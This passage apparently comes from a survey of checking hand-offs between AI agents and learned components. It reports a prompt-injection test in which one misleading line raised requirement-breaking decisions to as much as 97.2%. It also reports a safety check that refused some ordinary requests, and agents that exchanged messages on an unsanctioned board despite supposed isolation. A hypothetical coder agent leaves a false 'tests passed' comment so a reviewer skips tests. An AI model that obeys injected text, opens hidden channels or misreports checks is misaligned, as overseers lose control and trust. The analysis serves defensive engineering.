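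Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a contract on the content of a hand-off. In their system, an orchestrator reads the user's request and lists each requirement as an exact quotation with a formula that code can check. For the account-deletion task, an entry might be:

```
quote:  "Keep any account with an unpaid balance."
check:  amount_owed > 0  ⇒  action = keep
```

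Ordinary code removes any entry whose quotation is not in the request. It signs the list so it can detect later changes, and checks the final decision against every formula. If the decision fails, the agents may repair it once. If it fails again, the system refuses to act. Engineers can review this code in advance, but the requirements don't exist until a user makes a request, so the system has to check them at run time.

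The tasks were artificial and allowed only a few values for each setting, so every decision could be scored exactly. In runs with the model Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7 percent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model that saw the same information caught 59.0 percent. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no unsafe decisions remained, so the errors the code had missed came from the orchestrator's reading of the request.

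With no attacker, more runs ended in a decision that broke a requirement with the signed list than with a plain structured message. The rates were 11.1 and 2.8 percent on gpt-oss-20b, and 16.7 and 8.3 percent on gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

They also inserted one misleading line before the orchestrator wrote its list. The middle columns show how often the system then made a decision that broke a requirement. The last column shows results with an extra check on the list. This check blocked every such decision under attack but also refused some ordinary requests.

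| Model | Without the line | With the line | Ordinary requests refused by the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

The test of the extra check was easy, because the researchers took the check's word lists from the fixed sentences used in the attack. The orchestrator's interpretation of the request plays the same role as TaxiNet's estimate in the taxiing system, because if it is wrong, every later component can work correctly and still act on a wrong value.

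A doctoral project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology proposes contracts for hand-offs from any learned component to one that follows explicit rules. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, calls them "seam contracts". Each would have four parts:

- a schema that can include confidence, time and model version along with the data
- a numbered version of the rules for using the data
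- a monitor that checks each message against those rules and triggers a fallback if one fails
- a record of what the monitor checked and what the system decided

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.7, from an image taken 0.3 seconds ago. A monitor could use the image's timestamp to reject observations older than 0.5 seconds, but it could not tell from one message whether reports with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. Schuler leaves such questions to statistical tests outside the running system, and warns that a new model may keep the same schema while making different errors.

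The proposal is so far only a concept, with no tool or results. Schuler plans to build the tool and try it on a simulated perception system and an office assistant based on a language model, measuring how many violations the monitors catch, how much they slow the system down and which faults they miss after a component changes.

### Connections missing from the model

All these analyses cover only the connections in the model. Suppose the coder and the reviewer share a folder. The coder leaves a comment in a file saying that the tests have passed, and the reviewer reads it and skips the tests. Every declared message is correct and in the right order, so a protocol check finds no problem. Shared memory, databases and web pages can connect agents in the same way, much as the air in a room connected the heater and the windows in Kästner and colleagues' example.

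Some frameworks also let a running system add agents or change the permitted moves between steps. Xavier and colleagues point out that results for the old graph may no longer hold, so the system has to repeat the checks or forbid such changes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. The absence of a connection between agents in an architecture model is therefore an assumption that needs evidence, such as tests of file permissions and network rules.

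Agents may also fail to use the connections they have. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave agents a directory of others they could contact, but many contacted nobody unless the task named who held a missing document. One agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent in the directory had it. An architecture model would show the path between the two agents, but not that the first would never ask for the report.

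A monitor could compare recorded messages with the model, as Damera and Baras's monitor does for a robot, and list unexpected and unused connections. It would still miss messages sent through unrecorded channels.
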